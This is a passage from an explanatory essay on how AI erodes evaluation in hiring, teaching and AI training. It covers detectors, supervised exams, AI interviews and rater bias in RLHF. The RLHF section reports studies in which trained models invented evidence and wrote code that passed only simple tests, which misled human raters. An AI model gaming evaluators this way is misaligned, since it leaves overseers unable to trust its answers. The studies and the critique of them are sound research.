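In one of their examples, *s* is 10 and the employer hires half of the applicants. The employer values each applicant at *p* + 4*x*, where *p* is the applicant's rank by record, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. Applicants below the median have manipulation abilities between 10 and 20. For an applicant with *p* = 0.4, the best report requirement is 20.55. Someone with a hidden quality of 0.5 can't profitably reach it even with the highest manipulation ability, because 0.5 + 20 is less than 20.55. Someone with a hidden quality of 0.9 can, but only with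 a manipulation ability of at least 19.65, which 3.5% of such applicants have.

Setting the requirement just above what manipulation alone can achieve keeps out applicants with low hidden quality, but also most of those with high hidden quality. Fewer than one hire in a hundred comes through the second track. Hiring on records alone gives an average value of 2.75 per hire, and the second track adds about 0.002 after subtracting the applicants' costs. An employer who could see hidden quality directly would get 3.52. When manipulation ability is widely dispersed, the rule is close to the best possible, but even the best rule is hardly better than ignoring reports.

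The employer also has to know roughly the highest manipulation ability in each group, which would be difficult when AI tools improve every few months. If manipulation ability has no upper limit, the second track loses even this small advantage.

#### The cost to applicants

Qian and Yu count applicants' effort as a cost to society, but employers don't bear it and may ignore it. For an applicant with *x* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1, meeting a requirement of 1.2 has an effort cost of 0.49, about half the value of the job. If better tools raise everyone's manipulation ability by 5 and the employer raises the requirement to 6.2, the same people get hired, but this applicant's cost rises to 0.90.

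When reports no longer affect who is hired, an employer loses nothing by no longer requiring them, and applicants are spared the work. This is a practical reason not to ask for cover letters when recruiters barely use them, as seems to be the case with the Norwegian recruiters described earlier.

#### Does manipulation ability spread out?

Qian and Yu's main result assumes that differences in manipulation ability grow and that, among people with similar records, this ability is unrelated to hidden quality. The evidence on both assumptions is mixed. Freelancer.com's AI tool narrowed the gap between generic and careful writers, which looks more like differences in manipulation ability shrinking than growing. Yet tailoring scores were more dispersed by 2024, which is closer to what Qian and Yu assume.

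The second assumption fails if applicants who know the job are better at directing AI. In the experiment with ChatGPT-assisted pitches, this seemed to be true of experts with limited English. An employer could then still learn something about an applicant from a report, because improving it with AI would take some of the same skill as the job.

Real reports also have a ceiling, unlike those in the model, where an employer can always demand a higher one. For example, a cover letter can only be so well tailored. Once nearly everyone reaches the ceiling, employers can't raise the requirement, and reports can become uninformative even if everyone is equally able to manipulate them.

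### A cheap test before the expensive one

Itai Ashlagi, Ramesh Johari, Jon Kleinberg and A. Murthy study a related problem in *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (2026). As Qian and Yu describe the model, proper evaluation is expensive, so an employer uses experience and imperfect application materials to decide whom to evaluate. As AI makes the materials less informative, the employer relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced applicants who would have done the job well. A relatively cheap intermediate assessment can restore these applicants' chances.

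This can happen without any prejudice against newcomers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a thorough interview costs $300 and reveals whether an applicant is good, and a good hire is worth $1,000. An interview is then worthwhile if the applicant's chance of being good is above 30%. Suppose also that half of the experienced applicants are good, but only a fifth of the inexperienced ones are.

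When 80% of good applicants and 20% of weak ones write polished letters, a polished letter raises an inexperienced applicant's chance of being good from 20% to 50%, and the employer offers an interview. Once letters no longer distinguish good applicants from weak ones, that chance stays at 20% and the employer interviews no inexperienced applicants. Experienced applicants still get interviews because their chance of being good is 50% even without a letter.

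Suppose the employer can use a $20 test that is as accurate as the letters used to be. Testing 100 inexperienced applicants costs $2,000, and 32 of them pass, including 16 who are good. Interviewing those 32 costs $9,600, and the 16 good hires are worth $16,000, which leaves a gain of $4,400. Interviewing all 100 without the test would lose $10,000.

The remedy works only if the intermediate test is cheap for the employer, is hard for AI to pass on the applicant's behalf, and distinguishes people well enough to justify its cost. A take-home task that Claude can complete would be no better than a letter, so the test may have to be supervised.

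Qian and Yu's second track needs no new assessment because it uses the reports that applicants already produce. But such a track can recover little when applicants differ widely in their ability to manipulate those reports, so an employer who can find a cheap, reliable test would probably do better to use it.

### Who loses

People without a track record are the most likely to lose out, including graduates, people changing careers, newcomers to online platforms and researchers at little-known institutions. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but Cui and colleagues present the harm to newcomers as a possible consequence of the shift towards reputation, not a finding.

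Figures on young people's employment look more alarming. SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford University, describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that found a marked fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, while older workers' employment in the same occupations held steady or grew. Gan puts the relative fall for people aged 22 to 25 at 16%. He also cites a study of 65 million American workers by Hosseini and Lichtinger. It found that junior employment fell by about 9% at firms that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI, compared with other firms, because hiring slowed rather than because more workers left.

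A shift towards track records would produce this pattern, but so would firms using AI for work they used to give to juniors. The cause might also be remote work rather than AI. Gan reports that Lambert and Schindler found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. When they accounted for remote work, the apparent effect of AI on hiring became much smaller and often disappeared. None of these studies shows whether employers became worse at recognising good juniors or wanted fewer of them.

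In open-source software, newcomers may even have had an easier time getting code accepted. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compares code changes made with and without AI. Among changes made without AI, those from people with no established role in the project took longer to be accepted, but maintainers accepted AI-assisted changes from these outsiders faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Most AI-assisted changes, including 79% of those accepted, received no review or comment from anyone but their author.

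These figures show that an overloaded evaluator can respond by checking less, not only by trusting fewer people. Newcomers then get in more easily, and the people who use the software bear the risk. The figures do not show that outsiders' work was good or that projects have stopped caring about reputation. Outsiders may have used AI mainly for small, safe changes, or in projects with few active members.

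## Finding out who did the work: detectors, supervised tests and interviews

Relying on track records shuts out people who have none. Evaluators can instead try to find out who did the work, or watch people do it. Methods range from software that checks an essay in seconds to half-hour interviews with each candidate.

### AI-text detectors

The cheapest method is an AI-text detector, a program that estimates from patterns in a text whether a language model wrote it. GPTZero, for example, measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies through the text, while its competitor Pangram uses a trained neural network. A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the passage a student copied, but the University of Kentucky notes in its guidance on detectors that they have no such source to show, so a teacher can't check the result.

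Early detectors made many mistakes. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 test of 14 detectors by Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which overall accuracy was below 80% and the detectors missed about half of AI-written passages that had been edited or paraphrased. The errors could also affect some groups more than others. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays on average, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

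The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) argues that comparisons between groups of writers also pick up differences in topic and writing habits. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software, replied that its detector had a significant gap only for texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words.

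Newer detectors are much better. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages that established authors wrote before ChatGPT, and on passages by three leading AI models. The models wrote half of their passages from a short prompt and the other half in imitation of a particular author.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, short prompt | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
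|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% |

Professional authors are not typical students, but Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found similarly few false alarms among ordinary applicants. They ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost nobody in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and they found no higher rate of false positives for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. By 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero confidently classified as AI-written, although all of them had signed a statement that they had not used AI.

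A correct flag may not show who did the thinking. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model improve the prose of 642 academic abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15. After the rewrite, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. The researchers had instructed the model to do more than correct grammar, so the flags were correct in that AI had shaped the wording. But the ideas were still the authors', and some universities allow this kind of help.

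Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. Both detectors missed more than 96% of the rewritten abstracts. An honest student who asks a chatbot to polish a draft may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it. The test used only one humanizer, and detectors may improve. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2026 comparison on 160 documents in which one detector did well even on disguised text.

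### What a flag proves

The chance that a flag is right depends on the detector's error rates and on how many people used AI. Suppose that AI wrote 20 of 1,000 essays, and that a detector catches 82% of AI essays and wrongly flags 4% of human ones, as the weakest detector in Epoch AI's test did. It will flag about 16 AI essays and 39 human ones, so a flagged essay has only a 30% chance of being AI-written. If AI wrote 200 of the essays, the detector will flag 164 of them and 32 human ones, and the chance rises to 84%.

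The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. For the detectors of 2023, it uses the 61% error rate on TOEFL essays and a catch rate of 100% for AI essays, which is generous to them. The last column is for a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.6% of human ones. That 0.6% is roughly the highest error rate compatible with zero errors in 495 passages, though it may be somewhat too low because several passages came from each author.

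| Essays written by AI | Chance that a flag is right: 2023 detectors, non-native writers | 4% false positives | 0.6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 30% | 75% |
| 20% | 29% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 62% | 95% | 99% |

Good detectors can therefore estimate how common AI writing is in a large group, and a flag is reasonable cause to ask a student questions. It is weaker grounds for punishment, because a university that checks every essay will sometimes accuse honest students. If the false-positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, an honest student who hands in 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

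Evaluators who don't use a detector still suspect some work of being AI-written, but they are less accurate than detectors. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would find the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing). About a third of the essays they suspected were probably human. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for essay quality and whether AI had written them. An honest applicant whose prose happens to sound like AI may therefore lose marks without anyone recording the deduction or having to justify it.

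### Drafts and revision histories

Teachers can also ask for evidence of how a student produced the work, such as drafts, a document's revision history or a record of exchanges with a chatbot. Karr and colleagues recommend considering this evidence, together with the author's own explanation, before acting on a flag. Word processors save old versions automatically, so keeping these records takes students almost no effort, and teachers only have to read them when they have doubts.

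Karr and colleagues did not test how well such records identify the author, and students can fake them in obvious ways. A student can type out an AI's essay over several evenings, and a chatbot can write a rough draft as easily as a final one. A missing history doesn't prove much either, since some people write on paper or in a single sitting. The records are probably most useful to students answering a false accusation.

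### Supervised written exams

Supervision makes it much harder for someone else, or an AI, to do the work. Topaz and Bahl describe a study from before ChatGPT of 648 students in two online courses that introduced webcam supervision. Average scores were lower than in earlier, unsupervised classes, by 18.6 percentage points in one course and 13.5 in the other. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to less cheating, but some of it may have come from the stress of being recorded.

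In Steger and colleagues' meta-analysis of older ability tests, the gap was much smaller. Unsupervised scores were 0.2 standard deviations higher than supervised ones on average, mostly because of tasks whose answers were easy to look up. Chatbots can now answer many questions that a web search could not, so supervision probably matters for a wider range of exams than it did then.

A supervised exam requires a room, a fixed time and staff to watch, but one person can watch many students, and marking takes no longer than before. Some universities have decided that supervision is worthwhile, including Princeton, which has cut back on take-home finals, and the Norwegian university that moved its leadership exam into a supervised room.

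### Oral exams

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask follow-up questions until it is clear how much the student understands. The main drawback is the time it takes. A single examiner would have needed more than 21 hours, not counting breaks, to give a 15-minute exam to each of the 86 students who took the Brown midterm.

In *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests*, Mikhelson (2026) argues that oral exams are good at finding the limits of a student's knowledge but partly measure confidence and public-speaking skill. Critics also consider it unfair to ask students different questions. Mikhelson replies that exams such as the GMAT, a business-school admissions test, already adapt their questions to each candidate, and that fairness requires a common standard rather than identical questions.

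Mikhelson proposes an exam in which an AI questions the student through typed messages. The questions start simple and get harder. A student who gets stuck receives up to three increasingly specific hints and then the missing information, so they can continue with the topic even if they forget a formula. An answer earns γ × *V* points, where *V* depends on the difficulty of the question and the quality of the answer, and γ falls with each hint. For example, γ could be set so that a 10-point answer earns 8 points after one hint. Each level has a points cap, so a student can't make up for missing the hard questions by answering many easy ones.

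This would save most of the examiner's time and might make students less nervous. But Mikhelson's paper only describes a design and doesn't show that the marks are accurate. A student who types answers alone could also paste each question into another chatbot, so somebody would still have to supervise the room.

### Interviews as a test of understanding

Academic employers face a similar choice between judging finished work and questioning the person who submitted it. In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, Pal and Park (2026) report that a summit of mathematicians recommended giving less weight to the text of a dissertation and more to its defense. A working group in theoretical computer science proposed reading at most three works per applicant and adding chalk talks, in which applicants show their technical depth at a blackboard.

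In Pal and Park's model, researchers either study their field deeply or use AI to write many papers without understanding them. Applicants who understand their field always pass the interview, while the others fail with probability *τ*. Suppose a fifth of the applicants have many papers and understand their field, and two-fifths have many AI-written papers but don't understand it. If *τ* is 0.8, 71% of the applicants with many papers who pass the interview understand their field. If *τ* is 0.5, only 50% do.

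The interview also affects how people prepare for it. Let a job be worth *W*, and suppose deep study takes *δ* more effort than the shortcut, measured in the same units. If employers hire every applicant who has many papers and passes the interview, an applicant gains *W* − *δ* from deep study and (1 − *τ*)*W* on average from the shortcut, so deep study is the better choice when *τW* is greater than *δ*. A more searching interview raises *τ* and so gives more people a reason to learn. That reason disappears if employers value the papers enough to hire on those alone, because the interview result then makes no difference.

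### Interviews led by AI

Most employers can't afford to interview every applicant, but AI systems can now hold spoken interviews at much lower cost. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) gives a platform fee of about $20 for a 30-minute interview. At that price, interviewing 60 applicants for a $100 coding job would be expensive, but interviewing applicants for a permanent post would not.

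In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested such interviews with micro1, a recruitment platform affiliated with two of the paper's four authors. The AI asks about the skills a job requires, follows up on the answers for 30 to 40 minutes, and writes a report. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four engineering jobs completed the interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. A hiring manager who did not know about the groups then interviewed the applicants the recruiters had shortlisted. Of those chosen with the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from résumés alone. The true difference could plausibly be between about 1 and 34 percentage points.

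The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job to a process with or without the AI interview. Finalists from the process with the interview were 20 percentage points more likely to pass. But there were only 70 finalists, so the difference could be due to chance. In both experiments, passing meant impressing a manager in another interview, which is not the same as doing the job well.

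The interviews let recruiters check what applicants had written. About 21% of applicants who completed an interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no sign of it when the AI asked. An independent programmer who reviewed 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether someone had a skill. In older data from the platform, the reports helped most with junior candidates, raising the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with a rise from 0.78 to 0.86 for other candidates. AI interviews could therefore help newcomers whom employers overlook when relying on track records.

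They also shift much of the work to applicants. Three-quarters of the people invited in the second experiment did not complete the interview. About 6,400 people did, and they spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, for 35 places on the shortlist. People who completed it were more likely to have a new job five months later, even if they failed it, so the interview may have selected people who were looking for work more seriously.

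Interviews may also drive away applicants whom employers want. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different kinds of interview. Compared with no interview, recording answers with no interviewer present reduced the number who continued by 53%, and a live online interview with a person reduced it by 20%. Recorded interviews put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women more than men. Yet an AI tool's scores for the recordings predicted applicants' employment a year later at least twice as well as professional recruiters' scores did.

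#### The voice interview experiment

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a much larger experiment with a company that recruits customer-service workers in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The main comparison, between applicants assigned to a human and those assigned to the AI, covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

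In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, although the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. This suggests that recruiters weren't simply more lenient after AI interviews, since leniency should have made the extra hires weaker. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

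Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it covered the required topics more consistently. The result may also partly reflect that recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews they assessed, but had not taken part in the AI-led ones. The AI had technical problems in 7% of its interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company.

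These experiments are good evidence that AI can collect useful information from applicants, but weaker evidence that it can determine whether the answers are their own, because someone interviewed at home can read out answers from another AI tool. micro1's reports include an automated supervision score, but Aka and colleagues had no access to the system's internal workings. A firm could use AI interviews to decide whom to invite and then ask some of the same questions in person.

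### What the choice of interviewer reveals

When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% chose the AI. Those applicants scored lower on language and analytical tests than the ones who chose a human, so the choice itself is a signal of ability. For example, if half of the applicants were strong, and 70% of strong applicants and 86% of weak ones chose the AI, then 68% of those who chose a human would be strong, compared with 45% of those who chose the AI.

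Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the experiment to work out who gains when applicants choose their interviewer. If the firm ignores the choice, applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better, and the firm hires more people, including more weak ones. If the firm takes the choice into account without applicants knowing, it hires more accurately, which helps strong applicants and harms weak ones. Once applicants understand that their choice counts, the firm and strong applicants gain little, but weak applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

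In their simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results. A firm that offers a choice for applicants' convenience could avoid the problem by not telling recruiters what each person chose, but it would also lose the information.

### When more checking reduces information

Employers usually see both a polished product, such as an application, and some supervised evidence, such as a work trial. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can offer both. Applicants have either high or low ability, and the employer rates each at the average ability of everyone who submits the same evidence. Δ is the difference in ability between the two groups, and *Q* is the maximum amount of supervised evidence the employer can collect from each applicant, measured by the effort it would take someone of low ability.

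A low-ability applicant who passes for a high-ability one gains Δ. To prevent this, high-ability applicants must submit evidence that a low-ability applicant would have to give up at least Δ to match. They use supervised evidence first, because their advantage is greatest there. This covers *Q*, and a polished product makes up the remaining Δ − *Q*. If Δ is 1 and *Q* is 0.4, the product must be good enough that a low-ability applicant would have to give up 0.6 to match it. Once *Q* reaches 1, supervised evidence is enough on its own.

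More checking may do harm in Vaccari's model, which also includes a company that sells AI assistance and chooses its features and prices. When the evidence separates the two groups, only high-ability applicants buy assistance, which they use to help make the product that covers Δ − *Q*. As *Q* rises, they need less assistance and the company earns less from them, so it may make more money by helping low-ability applicants imitate them.

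In Vaccari's example, Δ is 1 and 95% of applicants have high ability. Without supervised evidence, the employer can identify each applicant's ability from the products. When a rule requires a capacity of 0.9, the company switches to serving low-ability applicants, and everyone submits the same product and the same supervised evidence. If low ability is 0 and high ability is 1, the employer now rates everyone at 0.95, and the mean squared error rises from zero to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

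Low-ability applicants go along with this because they get a rating of 0.95 and give up only 0.9 for the supervised evidence and a little for the product. High-ability applicants could still stand out with a much better product, but they would give up more to make it than the 0.05 it would add to their rating. Raising the capacity to 1 would separate the groups again, so in this example a partial check is worse than either no check or a complete one.

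An employer who foresaw this would not choose a capacity of 0.9, so the problem arises when someone else, such as a regulator, sets the minimum. Vaccari proves that such cases are possible but does not show that they are common. The example also depends on a single company that designs and prices its tool around people trying to prove their ability. If several companies offer the same tool and have already paid to develop it, competition restores full information in the model. In practice, a supervised test may add little if weaker candidates can meet its standard with enough effort and use AI for everything else.

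### Anxiety, disability, distance and narrow tests

Supervised tests can also misjudge people, because some candidates know the material but perform badly when someone is watching. As with the Brown exams, the effect on the ranking depends on how much anxiety differs between people, not on how far it lowers the average. Under Topaz and Bahl's assumptions of a standard deviation of 12 points for proficiency and 7 for luck, the correlation between score and proficiency is 12/√(12² + 7²), or 0.86. If differences in anxiety add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points, unrelated to proficiency or luck, the correlation falls to 0.81.

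That loss is small compared with the loss from an exam for which AI may have written many of the answers. But anxiety can hurt the same people each time, so its effects may not even out over several exams as luck tends to. Low-stakes practice and several short tests instead of one long test may help these people more than returning to unsupervised work.

For disabled candidates, a timed handwritten exam or a fast conversation may test the disability instead of the subject. Extra time, a separate room or a keyboard can often solve this without giving up supervision. Using a detector to check unsupervised work is also risky for some disabled candidates, since there are anecdotal reports of people and detectors mistaking autistic writing for AI. Accusations are also hard on students, whatever the outcome. Topaz and Bahl cite interviews in which students who had been through proceedings over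 paid ghostwriting described "mess, stress and trauma".

Remote candidates are harder to supervise. A candidate in another country can take a test over video, but the camera may not show a second screen or an earpiece. Local test centers offer better supervision but cost more. An employer can limit travel by inviting only finalists, but by then a misleading application may have kept a better candidate off the shortlist.

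A two-hour test can't show whether someone can do research, revise an argument over several weeks or finish a large program, so replacing all coursework with exams would leave these abilities unmeasured. Teachers can keep the long project and add a short supervised conversation about it, as the programming course that allowed AI did with its code interviews. The project shows what students can produce with time and tools, and the conversation tests whether they understand it. Students could have AI do the project and then study it well enough to answer questions, but they would have to learn much of what the course was meant to teach.

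## Why people who rate AI answers reward polish

Companies that develop AI models pay people to rate written answers. Employers and teachers can question the person who submitted a piece of work, but these raters have only the answer. They have to decide whether it is correct and useful, often within minutes and on subjects they may know little about. Developers then train models on these ratings, so a preference for polished answers over correct ones affects what the models learn to write.

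### How models learn from raters

A language model first learns to continue text, which does not make it good at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a version of Llama 3.1 with only this first stage of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush but then continued with text about the governor of Florida and John McCain.

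Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches the model to write answers that people would probably prefer. It usually has five steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as questions and requests from users.
2. The model writes two or more answers to each prompt.
3. A rater reads the answers and chooses the better one.
4. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score.
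5. The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is *σ*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where *r* is an answer's score and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted probability is 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training reduces the total penalty by raising the scores of answers that raters chose and lowering the scores of those they rejected.

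When a rater chooses between two answers, the data show which one was chosen but not why. If one answer is short and correct and the other is longer and better organised but gives a wrong date, a rater who misses the mistake may choose the longer one. The developer's data will then look the same as if that answer had been better. As Oprea and Bâra point out, the reward model may then learn to favour length or politeness instead of quality. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, but wrong choices cause the same problem there.

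In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues distinguish between an answer's correctness, a rater's approval of it and the score a reward model gives it. A reward model can mispredict what raters would approve, but even one that predicted approval perfectly would reward wrong answers if raters approved of them.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found a large gap between raters' impressions of a model and its knowledge. They studied a cheap alternative to RLHF, in which developers train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Then 71 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without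 knowing which model wrote each answer. The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

| | LLaMA | LLaMA trained to imitate ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of factual questions | 20 | 15 | 31 |
| Answers with an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |

The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style but no new knowledge. When Gudibande and colleagues asked how one machine-learning algorithm improved on another, the best imitation model gave a completely wrong answer in the same format as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary.

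However, the crowdworkers rated answers to a broad mix of requests, not answers to the factual test. Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding questions from the mix because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably. The imitation models may have been nearly as good as ChatGPT on some of the remaining requests. The study therefore shows that good ratings can hide a large gap in knowledge, but it does not measure how often raters approved a wrong answer. Imitation could also improve factual accuracy somewhat. When Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27.

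*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) later found a similar response to the appearance of thoroughness. Evaluators judged AI answers over three rounds and tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, even when the references were not credible or relevant. They also missed contradictions and factual errors because the answers were so dense.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone more directly. They had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and Hosking and colleagues checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

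| Hidden instruction about tone | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Even if every answer that crowdworkers marked as wrong was wrong, they caught only about a fifth of the wrong answers when the model had no instruction about tone, fewer than a tenth of the confident wrong answers, and just over half of the cautious ones. Confident answers were at least as likely to be wrong as those written without a tone instruction, but crowdworkers marked half as many of them as wrong.

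The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per instruction, so the true error rates are uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. Besides differing in tone, cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The crowdworkers' instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

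Hosking and colleagues also found a halo effect. They sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though relevance has no bearing on whether a statement is true. Their bad impression of the answer as a whole seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

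Overall ratings reflected factual errors even less. Other crowdworkers rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. In a related experiment, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did.

Later research suggests that length has a similar effect on perceived accuracy. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that people considered longer answers more factual and informative. But the researchers did not check the facts in the answers, so those judgments may have been correct.

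### Wrong answers after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF itself makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. In one task, 35 freelancers, all experienced readers, judged answers to questions about a long story. They saw the story, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

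| Task | Rise in raters' approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. On the story questions, the model invented evidence or picked out misleading passages, and its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. With the reward model trained for the task, the freelancers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. In programming, the model learned to write code that passed the few simple tests people tended to try but failed more thorough ones.

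Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. During RLHF, the language model received only the beginning of each story, which left about 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The language model therefore had little opportunity to get a higher score by being correct.

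Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the story questions with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer version of Llama and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not retrain the models for the other two settings in the table, but they found about a third of the programming problems had also reached the model incomplete.

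According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the missing information as realistic, because human raters often cannot read everything either. That is a reason to study raters with little information, but it does not make this setup typical of RLHF. A developer would normally give the model the text it had to answer questions about.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Its results about people are more robust, since Chandna and colleagues criticized the training and did not repeat the human study. The freelancers had the whole story and a financial incentive to be right, but they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were persuasive enough.

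### What people want and what they reward

The raters in that experiment had to judge correctness, but raters in RLHF usually say which answer they prefer. Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, to find out what people reward when they can use their own criteria. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important various qualities of an AI answer were to them, from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90 and being "factual and informative" averaged 89, compared with 70 for creativity and 54 for reflecting the participant's values. The participants then talked to AI models, with up to four models answering each opening message, and rated every answer from 1 to 100.

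Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message, allowing for which model had written each one. Length had the strongest relationship with the ratings:

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Cautious phrases | about 0 |
| Refusals or statements about being an AI | −2.1 |

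The survey did not ask about length, formatting or refusals, and participants' answers did not predict how much weight they would give to length. On average, people who cared more about a quality than others did were also no more likely to reward the text feature that Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent it.

People who said they wanted accuracy may have meant it, and used length to judge how informative an answer was. Some of the measures were crude. Chen and colleagues, for example, measured "factual and informative" by counting numbers and capitalised words. When they instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people tended to favour models with a reputation for the qualities they cared about.

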